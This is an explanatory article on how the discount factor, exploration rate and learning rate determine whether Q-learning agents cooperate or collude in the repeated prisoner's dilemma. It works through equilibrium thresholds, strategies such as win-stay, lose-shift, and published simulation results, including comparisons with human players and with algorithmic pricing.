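# How learning settings lead AI agents to cooperate or to collude

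## What are the agents, the game and the settings?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called a learning agent, improves by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that have earned high rewards. When several learning agents share an environment, each agent's reward also depends on what the others do. Sometimes they end up helping one another, and sometimes each takes a small gain for itself and all of them end up worse off. Which outcome they reach depends partly on three numbers that a designer chooses before training. These set how much future rewards count, how often the agent acts at random, and how strongly one experience changes it.

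Much of the theory about these settings comes from two agents playing the prisoner's dilemma many thousands of times. The game is simple enough to solve by hand, but it still contains the conflict between private and common interest that makes cooperation hard.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each round two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). A player gets T for defecting against a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating with a defector. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, use T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, which gives this game (the row player's payoff comes first):

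| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.2, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting scores 1.5 instead of 1, and against a defector it scores 0 instead of −0.2. But if both defect, each scores 0, when each could have scored 1 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, because 1.5 and −0.2 average 0.65 a round.

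In a single round, the players cannot escape mutual defection. When the game repeats, a player can base its next move on what has already happened. A memory-one player sees only the previous round, so it is in one of four situations, CC, CD, DC or DD, with its own action written first. A strategy that picks a definite action in each situation is a list of four choices, so there are 16 possible strategies and 256 possible pairs. Four of the 16 matter most. The last column of the table shows what happens when both players use the same strategy and one of them defects by accident after a round of mutual cooperation.

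| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | After one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | Both defect from then on |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | Both defect until both happen to cooperate at once |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation again |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | The players take turns defecting |

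"Cooperation" in this literature means only that the two players benefit each other. Whether that is welcome depends on whether it harms anyone else. Two delivery robots that give way to each other in a corridor harm nobody, but rival shops that cooperate by keeping prices high make their customers pay more. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) have pricing in mind in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and they call every strategy other than always defect "collusive", though the mathematics is the same whichever word is used.

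### One update, worked by hand

The standard learning rule here is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of eight numbers, one for each action in each of the four situations. Each number is a Q-value: the agent's current estimate of the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that will follow if it takes that action now and its best actions afterwards. After every round the agent changes a single entry:

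Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) ]

Here s is the situation the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the new situation. The term "max Q(s′, ·)" is the larger of the two Q-values in s′. The expression in square brackets adds the reward just received to what the agent expects to receive later. This gives a new estimate, which the rule mixes with the old one.

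The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of a reward one round later relative to a reward now. A payoff of 1 in every round forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5, 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The smaller α is, the more of the old experience the agent retains (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*). The exploration rate ε, which doesn't appear in the formula, is the chance that the agent ignores its table for one round and picks an action at random.

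In an example with γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, both players have just defected. In the agent's table, defecting again has a value of 3 and cooperating has a value of 2, so the agent would normally defect. But one time in ten it chooses between the two actions at random, with equal probability, so it has a 5% chance of cooperating. If it does cooperate, and the other player cooperates in the same round, the agent receives 1 and moves to the situation CC, where its best Q-value is, say, 6. The bracket equals 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the entry for cooperating after mutual defection rises from 2 to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 2.44.

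Changing any one of the settings alters this result. With γ = 0, the bracket is just the reward of 1, so the entry for cooperating falls to 1.9 instead of rising. With α = 0.5, the entry rises to 4.2, above the 3 for defecting, so a single coincidence reverses the agent's choice. At α = 0.1, that would take three such rounds if the entry for defecting stayed the same. With ε = 0, the agent is certain to defect in this round and learns nothing about cooperating.

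If both players are learners whose tables favour defecting, they cooperate in the same round only when both explore by cooperating, which has a chance of 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. The rarity of such coincidences is much of the reason learning to cooperate is slow.

Published versions of the set-up differ in ways that affect what their numbers mean. In Barfuss and Meylahn's convention, which the example follows, the random pick can be the better-looking action, so ε = 0.1 means a 5% chance of taking the worse-looking one. Bertrand and colleagues define ε as that chance itself, so their 0.1 means twice as much exploration. They also train in self-play, with both players sharing one table, while Barfuss and Meylahn give each player its own. Barfuss and Meylahn use Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that replaces the maximum in the formula with an average of the Q-values of the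 agent's possible next actions, weighted by how often it takes them. If the two Q-values after CC were 6 and 5, Q-learning would use 6 and Expected SARSA, at ε = 0.1, would use 5.95. This small difference grows with ε. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, from June 2026, still uses the same four situations and eight numbers, with α and ε both at 0.10.

### Why another learner makes the world unstable

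An agent explores because it can correct its estimate of an action's value only by trying that action. Q-learning is proven to find the true values when a single agent learns in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, list the proof's conditions: the agent stores its estimates in a table, keeps trying every action in every situation, and lowers the learning rate over time in a suitable way.

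Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, show what happens when a learner stops revisiting a situation. They trained a Q-learner against a fixed opponent that used grim trigger, with γ at 0.2, so low that always defecting is the best reply. The Q-learner learned grim trigger instead. Once it had defected for the first time, its opponent defected for good, and mutual cooperation (CC) never recurred. In each run, the learner therefore saw the result of defecting after mutual cooperation only once, which was not enough to correct its estimate. When Usui and Ueda made the opponent err in 1% of its moves, mutual cooperation recurred from time to time, and the learner correctly learned to always defect.

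A second learner causes a deeper problem. Littman observed in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the usual formulation of reinforcement learning can only treat other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. An opponent that is also learning breaks this assumption. The agent's Q-values summarise how the opponent behaved over the past few hundred or few thousand rounds, but the opponent may have changed since then, partly in response to the agent's actions. This makes the environment non-stationary, so the proof no longer applies and more experience may not improve the agent's estimates.

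### Where two learners can settle

The process could settle at a learning equilibrium, a combination of strategies that the agents' own updates no longer change. In practice, each player's strategy is then the best reply to the other's, since otherwise the Q-values would eventually favour a different action.

Usui and Ueda tested each of the 16 memory-one strategies. They assumed that the opponent used the strategy, solved the equations for the learner's Q-values, and checked whether those values led the learner to the same strategy. Three strategies passed this test over a whole range of discount factors γ. Always defect passes at any γ, and grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift pass if the agents are patient enough. This left open whether two players could settle on different strategies. Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One*, used computer algebra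 to check every pair and found that no pair of different strategies was an equilibrium. They also examined stag hunt and hawk-dove, and win-stay, lose-shift was the only strategy that could be an equilibrium in all three games.

These results assume very little exploration and a memory of one round. The list grows with a longer memory, as *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) shows for two rounds.

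Surprisingly, the list doesn't include tit-for-tat, the most famous cooperative strategy. An opponent playing tit-for-tat simply copies the agent's last move. The agent has just cooperated in both CC and CD, so the opponent will cooperate next in either case, and the agent faces the same future. Its Q-values must then be the same in both situations, and so must its best action. But tit-for-tat means cooperating after CC and defecting after CD. A learner could arrive at that only if the two actions were worth exactly the same, which would take a very unlikely combination of payoffs and discount factor.

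Without exploration and with γ = 0.9, a learner facing tit-for-tat does better after CD to cooperate than to retaliate as tit-for-tat prescribes. Cooperating restores mutual cooperation for good, which is worth 10, while retaliating starts an endless alternation of 1.5 and −0.2, worth about 6.9. In fact, the learner's best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate in all four situations. Once it does that, the other learner's best reply is to defect every time, which ends mutual cooperation.

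Two cooperative-looking strategies remain, and only win-stay, lose-shift sustains cooperation among agents that explore. After a stray defection, two grim-trigger players return to cooperating only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, while two win-stay, lose-shift players return in two rounds. At ε = 0.1, in the convention of the worked example, the long-run share of rounds with mutual cooperation is about 2.5% for two grim-trigger players and about 82% for two win-stay, lose-shift players. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) likewise classes grim trigger as an inefficient equilibrium, with an average payoff that shrinks towards zero as the error rate does. Whether memory-one agents learn to cooperate therefore depends mostly on whether they learn win-stay, lose-shift.

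### From little cooperation to a lot

In early experiments, reported in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained a variety of Q-learners. All of them learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat opponent, but they struggled against another Q-learner. Agents did best in that setting when they remembered more rounds, stored their estimates in tables instead of neural networks and explored for longer. Waltman and Kaymak report that the agents without memory always learned to defect. Barfuss and Meylahn later found that memory-one agents could learn to cooperate almost all the time. They started 1,000 pairs from random Q-values, with γ = 0.98, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, and the agents took on the order of a million rounds to reach that level of cooperation. They infer that Sandholm and Crites had allowed too few rounds and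 too little exploration to see much cooperation. This is plausible, but they based it on their own runs and did not repeat the 1996 experiments.

Even the result for agents without memory depends on the settings. These agents cannot punish a defection, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone). Waltman and Kaymak nevertheless proved that such agents can converge to mutual cooperation. In their model α is 1, so each estimate is the last payoff, and the agents explore extremely rarely, trying an action less often the worse it looks. They converge to cooperation if R − P is more than twice P − S. With the payoffs used here, R − P is 1 and twice P − S is 0.4, so the condition holds. One exploratory defection is enough to end mutual cooperation, while ending mutual defection requires both agents to explore cooperation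 in the same round. But the agents estimate that defecting would lose them 1 and that cooperating would lose them only 0.2 each, so two simultaneous cooperative moves are more likely than a single defection. Agents can therefore spend nearly all their time on an outcome that isn't a Nash equilibrium, so knowing the equilibria is not enough to predict what learners will do.

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies goes away if we separate three questions: whether a cooperative equilibrium exists, whether learners reach it, and how long they take. Whether one exists depends on the payoffs, γ and ε, and for memory-one agents we can work it out with algebra. Whether learners reach it depends on the learning rate, their initial Q-values and luck. Even very patient agents can end up always defecting, because that is an equilibrium at any discount factor. The region of starting points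 from which learning ends in a given equilibrium is its basin of attraction, and a cooperative equilibrium with a tiny basin is of little use to a designer. Learning time matters because a pair that needs a million rounds to learn to cooperate will look like a pair of defectors in a study that stops after ten thousand.

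## How patient must the agents be?

An agent that defects on a cooperator gains reward immediately but loses reward in later rounds. A cooperative equilibrium therefore exists only if the discount factor γ gives those later rounds enough weight. If exploration is rare enough to ignore, a few lines of algebra give the minimum γ for each strategy.

### The minimum discount factor

Suppose that two players use win-stay, lose-shift and have just cooperated. If one of them now defects, it gets T in this round and 0 in the round of mutual defection that follows, and then both cooperate again. A player that keeps cooperating gets 1 in each of these two rounds. From the third round on, the two paths are identical, so the comparison needs only two rounds:

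Cooperate: 1 + γ × 1

Defect: T + γ × 0

Cooperating is better if γ > T − 1. With T = 1.5, γ must exceed 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.9 over the two rounds and defecting is worth 1.5. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 1.4, so the player defects.

The other situations add no conditions. After mutual defection, the opponent will cooperate, so the player faces the same choice as after mutual cooperation. After a round in which the actions differed, the opponent will defect. Defecting as well yields 0 and restores cooperation in the next round, while cooperating yields S, which is negative, and makes the opponent defect again.

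Grim trigger punishes defection more heavily than win-stay, lose-shift. A player that defects gets T once and 0 in every later round, while a player that keeps cooperating gets a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). Cooperating is better if 1/(1 − γ) > T, which rearranges to γ > (T − 1)/T. With T = 1.5, the threshold is 1/3. Because T is greater than 1, grim trigger's threshold is always lower than the one for win-stay, lose-shift. But grim trigger doesn't sustain cooperation among agents that explore, so the lower threshold is of little use to a designer.

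With win-stay, lose-shift, no amount of patience is enough if T is 2 or more, because γ would have to be at least 1. The defector gains at least 1 by defecting and loses only 1 in the single round of punishment. Grim trigger has no such limit. Barfuss and Meylahn derived more general conditions that include the exploration rate and reduce to the two thresholds given here when ε = 0.

Many papers state the same results for the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Mutual cooperation then pays each player b − c, and defecting on a cooperator pays b. Dividing all payoffs by b − c makes mutual cooperation worth 1 and T equal to b/(b − c). The threshold becomes c/(b − c) for win-stay, lose-shift and c/b for grim trigger. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the thresholds in these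 forms. If cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, the thresholds are again 0.5 and 1/3. Win-stay, lose-shift can work only if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

Geng and colleagues also proved that if every action a strategy pair prescribes is strictly better than the alternative, the pair is stable under learning, meaning that small disturbances to the Q-values die out. The same test applies to actor-critic learners, which store their strategy separately from their value estimates, so the thresholds are not specific to Q-learning.

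### Where learners start to cooperate

In *Q-Learning to Cooperate*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018) ran pairs of Q-learners at many discount factors, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. The agents started out acting entirely at random and gradually explored less. A run ended when neither agent's preferred actions had changed for 25,000 rounds, which took about 150,000 to 200,000 rounds on average. The economists measured how often both agents cooperated during those last 25,000 rounds.

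In the game used to study patience, T = 1.5, so the formulas give thresholds for γ of 1/3 for grim trigger and 1/2 for win-stay, lose-shift. As the theory predicts, there was practically no cooperation when γ was below 1/3. But cooperation didn't appear until γ was around 2/3. It then rose until γ reached about 0.95, after which it could fall again.

Part of the delay occurred because the agents almost never learned grim trigger, so its threshold made no difference to them. This does not explain why they also failed to reach win-stay, lose-shift at discount factors from 1/2 to 2/3, where it was an equilibrium. At intermediate discount factors, they cooperated mostly through win-stay, lose-shift. At higher ones, they settled on strategies that led to mutual cooperation once exploration had stopped but were not best replies to each other.

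Calvano and colleagues marked their report "Preliminary and incomplete" and left its conclusion blank. Their curve of cooperation against γ comes from one set of payoffs, so 2/3 and 0.95 are rough values for one game and one exploration schedule. The gap between the threshold and the start of cooperation is better supported, because it also appears in a larger and more recent study.

### Learners and people in the same games

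*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In every version, a player received 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The reward R for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and γ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. For the people, γ was the chance that the game would continue after each round, so games lasted 2, 4, 10 or 20 rounds on average. The human data came from earlier laboratory experiments for eight versions and from 240 newly recruited participants for the other four.

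For each version, they trained 1,000 pairs of memory-one Q-learners with a learning rate of α = 0.15. Exploration faded to zero during training, which stopped once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. They set the amount of exploration so that random moves alone would be expected to update each Q-value 20 times in the main runs and 1,000 times in others.

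Each cell of the table gives the percentage of cooperative moves by Q-learners with little exploration, Q-learners with much exploration, and people, in that order. The thresholds in the last two rows use payoffs converted back to the scale on which mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, by subtracting 25 from each payoff and dividing the result by R − 25.

| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
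|---|---|---|---|
| **γ = 0.5** | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 21 | 3 / 0 / 45 |
| **γ = 0.75** | 0 / 0 / 19 | 0 / 0 / 60 | 31 / 27 / 68 |
| **γ = 0.9** | 9 / 0 / 36 | 39 / 20 / 80 | 66 / 81 / 89 |
| **γ = 0.95** | 38 / 8 / 52 | 55 / 85 / 83 | 60 / 91 / 88 |
| **Threshold, win-stay, lose-shift** | none | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| **Threshold, grim trigger** | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The learners needed far more patience than the thresholds require. With R = 48 and γ = 0.5, both cooperative strategies are equilibria by a wide margin, yet the learners cooperated in at most 3% of moves, while people cooperated in 45%. With R = 40 and γ = 0.75, the learners cooperated in almost no moves, while people cooperated in 60%.

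The column for R = 32 shows the opposite mismatch. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium there at γ = 0.95, but the two-round comparison contradicts this because defecting is worth 50 + 0.95 × 25 = 73.75 and cooperating is worth 32 + 0.95 × 32 = 62.4. Learners that explored little still cooperated in 38% of moves, compared with 8% for those that explored a lot. This suggests that many of the cooperating pairs had stopped exploring before they found out that defection paid better.

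With little exploration, people cooperated more than the learners in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With much exploration, the learners cooperated more than people in two versions, those with γ = 0.95 and R = 40 or 48, by 2 and 4 percentage points. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) had reported that neither group clearly cooperated more. Their 2026 conclusion that people tend to cooperate more fits the main runs, but the size of the gap and sometimes its direction depend on how much the learners explore.

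The comparison is not exact, because people changed partners between games while each learner kept the same partner throughout. When the economists rematched learners in groups of ten, cooperation fell below 10% in every version except the two with γ = 0.95 and R of at least 40, so the difference in matching doesn't explain the learners' lower rates. People also have a lifetime of experience dealing with others, while a Q-learner starts with arbitrary numbers in a table.

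At R = 48, cooperation among the learners with little exploration fell from 66% to 60% as γ rose from 0.9 to 0.95. It fell because a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift became more common, rising from 56% to 64% of the learners. The strategy cooperates only after mutual defection, so two players who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperate half the time. Among the learners with much exploration, cooperation rose from 81% to 91%. Among people, it fell by one percentage point, but each version had only six independent groups of participants, so little can be concluded from such a small change.

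### Predicting where cooperation begins

Neither threshold contains S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Yet Calvano and colleagues found that changing S substantially affected how much their agents cooperated. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, built a predictor that takes S into account.

Schaefer starts with an imaginary population in which a share p of the members play grim trigger and the rest always defect. Grim trigger earns more and spreads if p is above a tipping point, while always defect earns more and spreads if p is below it. Economists who study people in the laboratory already use this tipping point to predict behavior. They expect cooperation when it is below 50%, because grim trigger then wins from more than half of the possible starting shares.

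Schaefer's predictor also measures how strongly the population moves in each direction. Divide all payoffs by T and average them over the discounted future. Grim trigger's advantage over always defect is then

A(p) = a × p − b × (1 − p), with a = 1/T − (1 − γ) and b = (1 − γ) × (−S)/T

Here a is what grim trigger gains when it meets another grim-trigger player, and b is what it loses when it meets a defector. The tipping point is b/(a + b), where the advantage is zero. Schaefer multiplies the advantage by p(1 − p) and adds up the result from the tipping point to p = 1, which gives the pull towards cooperation. The same sum from p = 0 to the tipping point, with the sign reversed, gives the pull towards defection. In physical terms, the population is a ball on a hilltop with a valley on either side, and the two pulls are the depths of the valleys. The prediction is that cooperative strategies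 begin to appear when

(pull towards cooperation) / (pull towards defection) = γ/(1 − γ) × K(α) × ε

Schaefer estimated the correction K(α) from simulations. It rises from about 31 at α = 0.01 to about 1,400 at α = 0.1, so agents that explore more or learn faster need a stronger pull towards cooperation.

With T = 1.5, γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 (where the random pick can be the better action), the right-hand side is about 130. If S = −0.2, the ratio of the pulls is about 40,000, so the formula predicts cooperation. If S = −2, the ratio is only about 50, so the formula predicts defection. Only Schaefer's ratio separates the two games, because the thresholds for win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger are the same in both, and the tipping points, 2% and 19%, are both well below 50%.

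The simulations behind the formula covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs and settings, with 100 games of a million rounds for each. Schaefer counted a pair's strategies as cooperative if they led out of mutual defection and never left one player exploited more than half the time, a definition that excludes grim trigger. The formula predicted well where cooperation would begin when γ was far above grim trigger's threshold. Nearer the threshold, the shift from defection to cooperation was more gradual, and some slow-learning pairs cooperated where the formula predicted defection.

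Schaefer fitted K(α) to the same simulations that the formula describes, rather than deriving the formula from the learning rule. The formula is therefore best read as a summary of how Q-learners behave within the tested range, with α and ε between 0.01 and 0.1. In the formula, a worse S always makes cooperation less likely, whereas in their preliminary report, Calvano and colleagues found that the effect of S changed direction at a high T, which they could not explain.

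Schaefer also compared the learners with people in 24 laboratory versions of the game. People have no exploration rate, so Schaefer assumed the correction K(α) × ε equals 1 for them. The correlation between the cooperation rates of learners and people was above 0.8. Kasberger and colleagues found lower cooperation rates among learners, which is compatible with this correlation because two groups can respond to the same incentives and still differ in how much they cooperate.

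### Why extreme patience can backfire

In equilibrium theory, more patience makes cooperation easier to sustain. But a learner has to estimate its future rewards, and this becomes harder as γ approaches 1.

The table shows why, for two players who use win-stay, lose-shift with T = 1.5. As γ approaches 1, the value of steady cooperation, 1/(1 − γ), grows without limit, but the advantage of cooperating over defecting once, 1 + γ − T, never exceeds 0.5. The agent must therefore detect a difference that is an ever smaller fraction of the values in its own table.

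| γ | Value of steady cooperation | Advantage of cooperating | Advantage as a share of value | Updates needed to halve an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.40 | 4% | 69 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.5% | 693 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.499 | 0.05% | 6,931 |

The last column follows from the Q-learning rule with α = 0.1. If both players keep cooperating, each update of the Q-value for cooperating uses that same Q-value as its estimate of the future, so it reduces any error only slightly, multiplying it by 1 − α(1 − γ). This factor is 0.99 at γ = 0.9 and 0.9999 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, a 1% error in the value of steady cooperation is twice the advantage the agent needs to detect.

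This arithmetic is certain, but its link to the fall in cooperation is a conjecture. Calvano and colleagues suggested that γ might affect the speed of learning when α stays fixed, but did not test this. The idea is plausible for their set-up because exploration faded on a schedule that didn't depend on γ, so slower learners had less chance to correct their mistakes before it ended. The runs by Kasberger and colleagues in which more exploration removed the fall at R = 48 also fit this explanation. But they directly observed a shift towards an alternating strategy, which could have causes other than slow learning. A direct test would lengthen both training and exploration in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which neither group did.

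Very patient agents can learn to cooperate. Barfuss and Meylahn trained highly cooperative pairs with a γ higher than the value at which cooperation began to fall in the preliminary report, but these agents never stopped exploring.

### How long is a step?

A discount factor γ applies to one step, so the patience it implies depends on how long a step lasts. The weight of a reward one year away is γ raised to the power of the number of steps in a year. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that γ = 0.99 per half hour comes to about 10⁻⁷⁷ per year. With two-hour steps it is about 10⁻²⁰. An agent that looks very patient may therefore give almost no weight to rewards more than a few days away.

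One remedy is to choose γ to give a sensible yearly discount. For a reward one year away to keep 95% of its value, γ must be about 0.999997 per half hour. Steady cooperation, at a reward of 1 per step, is then worth about 340,000, but its advantage over defecting once is still below 0.5. Frick notes that such large Q-values cause numerical problems. With α = 0.1, halving an error in the value of steady cooperation would take about 2.4 million updates, or 135 years of half-hour steps. Shorter steps don't help, because γ must then be closer to 1 and the number of updates rises in proportion. An agent may pick the right action long before its values are accurate, so training could take much less than 135 years.

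In theory, shorter steps favour cooperation because they make the equilibrium conditions easier to meet. If the other player can respond within half an hour instead of a day, a defector keeps its gain for less time, and γ per step is closer to 1 for the same yearly discount rate. However, shorter steps also make the discounted values harder to learn.

Alternatively, the agent can drop the discount factor and maximise its average reward per step over the long run. Frick trained pricing algorithms this way. The agent keeps a running estimate of its average reward and judges each action by how far the rewards that follow exceed or fall short of that average. For two players who use win-stay, lose-shift with T = 1.5, the average is 1. Defecting once brings 1.5, which is 0.5 above the average, and then 0, which is 1 below it. This is a net loss of 0.5, so the agent should cooperate. The comparison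 is the same as before with γ = 1, but the numbers stay small because the agent no longer adds up infinitely many rewards.

Frick gives a second reason, which applies to agents that use neural networks instead of tables. A table can represent every possible strategy, and one of them is best in every situation. A network of limited size may have to accept a worse result in one situation to get a better one in another. Discounted reward then gives no clear ranking of the strategies, but average reward does.

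The method has drawbacks. The long-run average gives no weight to any finite stretch of time, so a pair that defects for a million rounds and then cooperates forever scores as well as one that cooperates from the start. The average must also not depend on where the agents start. Two grim-trigger players that never explore violate this condition, since they cooperate forever if they start in mutual cooperation and defect forever if they don't. The question of patience also remains. Frick still had to choose a discount factor, 0.95 per step, to judge whether departing from the learned prices would be profitable. With a lower factor, more departures would have counted as profitable.

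## How much should the agents explore?

The thresholds for γ given so far assume that agents almost never act at random. When agents explore, random defections keep interrupting cooperation and reduce its rewards, so the agents must be more patient to sustain it. But agents that explore too little learn slowly, and they may keep cooperating only because they have not yet discovered that defection gives a higher reward. Unless stated otherwise, ε is the probability that an agent picks at random between the two actions, so it departs from its preferred action with probability ε/2.

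### How much exploration can cooperation survive?

Barfuss and Meylahn worked out when win-stay, lose-shift remains an equilibrium among agents that never stop exploring:

γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

When ε = 0, the formula reduces to the earlier threshold, γ > T − 1. The rest of the formula comes from comparing what a player loses by cooperating now with what it gains in the next round. Suppose T = 1.5, S = −0.2 and ε = 0.1, and both players have just cooperated. The other player has a 95% chance of cooperating again and a 5% chance of defecting by accident. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the first case and 0.2 more in the second, so a player who cooperates loses an average of 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.485 in this round.

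In return, cooperating makes the two actions more likely to match, and when they match, both players aim to cooperate in the next round. The actions match 95% of the time if the player cooperates and 5% if it defects, so cooperating raises the probability of a match by 0.9. A round in which both aim to cooperate is worth 0.9 more than one in which both aim to defect, because slips turn some intended cooperation into defection and some intended defection into cooperation. After that round, the expected payoffs are the same either way. The gain is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, discounted by one round, and cooperating is better if 0.81γ > 0.485, or γ > 0.60.

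Exploration barely changes the loss, but the gain shrinks in proportion to (1 − ε)². The table gives the results for this game at four exploration rates. Its last column shows how often two win-stay, lose-shift players both cooperate in the long run.

| ε | γ needed for win-stay, lose-shift | Range of γ for grim trigger | Rounds of mutual cooperation under win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
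| 0.01 | above 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.986 | 98% |
| 0.1 | above 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.90 | 82% |
| 0.2 | above 0.73 | 0.43 to 0.87 | 67% |
| 0.3 | above 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.89 | 54% |

When ε is above about 0.33, no discount factor is high enough. This limit depends on the payoffs. In the second game that Barfuss and Meylahn studied, with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25, an agent gains less by defecting on a cooperator, and the limit is 0.5.

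The formula applies to Expected SARSA, which accounts for the agent's own future slips. Repeating the calculation with Q-learning, which ignores them, lowers the cap in the first game from 0.33 to about 0.27.

Agents may fail to cooperate even when a cooperative equilibrium exists. Bertrand and colleagues saw no cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2 (0.4 in the convention used here) and attributed this to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being stable. But for their payoffs and γ = 0.6, the Q-learning calculation gives a cap on exploration of about 0.26 in their convention, so the strategy was still an equilibrium, though by a small margin. The learners probably failed to reach it or keep to it within the 2,000 rounds of each run.

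### Why patient agents abandon grim trigger

Grim trigger has both a lower and an upper limit on γ:

[2S + ε(1 − S − T)] / [(1 − ε)((2 − ε)S − εT)] > γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [(1 − ε)(2T − ε(S + T))]

As before, the lower limit exists because an impatient agent would rather take T now. The upper limit is more surprising because it means an agent can be too patient for grim trigger.

After a slip, two grim-trigger players return to cooperation only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which at ε = 0.01 happens once in 40,000 rounds on average. But if one of them deliberately cooperates in every round, only the other has to slip, which happens once in 200 rounds. Each round of cooperating with a defector loses the agent about 0.2. At γ = 0.99, mutual cooperation is worth about 50 more than mutual defection, even allowing for later slips. A one-in-200 chance of gaining 50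 is worth about 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 lost. A patient agent will therefore learn to cooperate after defection, which means it no longer plays grim trigger.

In the game with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25, an attempt loses 0.250 and gains 0.246, so grim trigger remains stable by a small margin. The formula gives the same result, since its upper limit is 0.986 in the first game, which is below 0.99, and 0.9903 in the second, which is just above it. Barfuss and Meylahn checked the prediction by running the learning process with chance averaged out, and at these settings the agents learned grim trigger only in the second game. Geng and colleagues also found that grim trigger becomes unstable when γ is large and ε is small, while win-stay, lose-shift stays stable.

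At γ = 0.99 in the first game, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium again once ε exceeds about 0.45. This doesn't help in practice, because at that exploration rate two grim-trigger players both cooperate in only about 11% of rounds.

### What too little exploration costs

Although these conditions seem to favour the smallest possible ε, a smaller ε makes it harder for two defectors to discover mutual cooperation. The coincidence that lets them do so occurs in one round in 400 at ε = 0.1, but in only one in 40,000 at ε = 0.01.

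Lower exploration also makes each attempt at cooperation less likely to succeed. At ε = 0.1, an agent that tries cooperating has a cooperating partner one time in 20, and at ε = 0.01, one time in 200. The rest of the time, it earns S and usually lowers its estimate of the value of cooperating. To leave mutual defection, the agents need several successes close together, which becomes much less likely as ε falls. Barfuss and Meylahn also found in their simulations that agents with low exploration rates learned more slowly.

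### Cooperation that rests on outdated estimates

Under-exploration can also produce cooperation with no equilibrium behind it. The clearest case involves agents without memory, which keep only two Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and for which defecting is always the better action. Geng and colleagues nevertheless found that in the donation game such agents can settle into a pattern of frequent cooperation if

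ε < 1 − √(c/b)

where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. If the benefit is three times the cost, the limit is about 0.42. Geng and colleagues call the pattern a pseudo-equilibrium. The two Q-values are equal there, and the agents keep switching between the two actions.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) described the mechanism earlier and called it spontaneous coupling. In the paper's game, each of two players has two dollars and can keep them or put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Contributing costs a player 2 − g and gives the other g, so this is a donation game, and the paper's limit on ε is the same as the one above.

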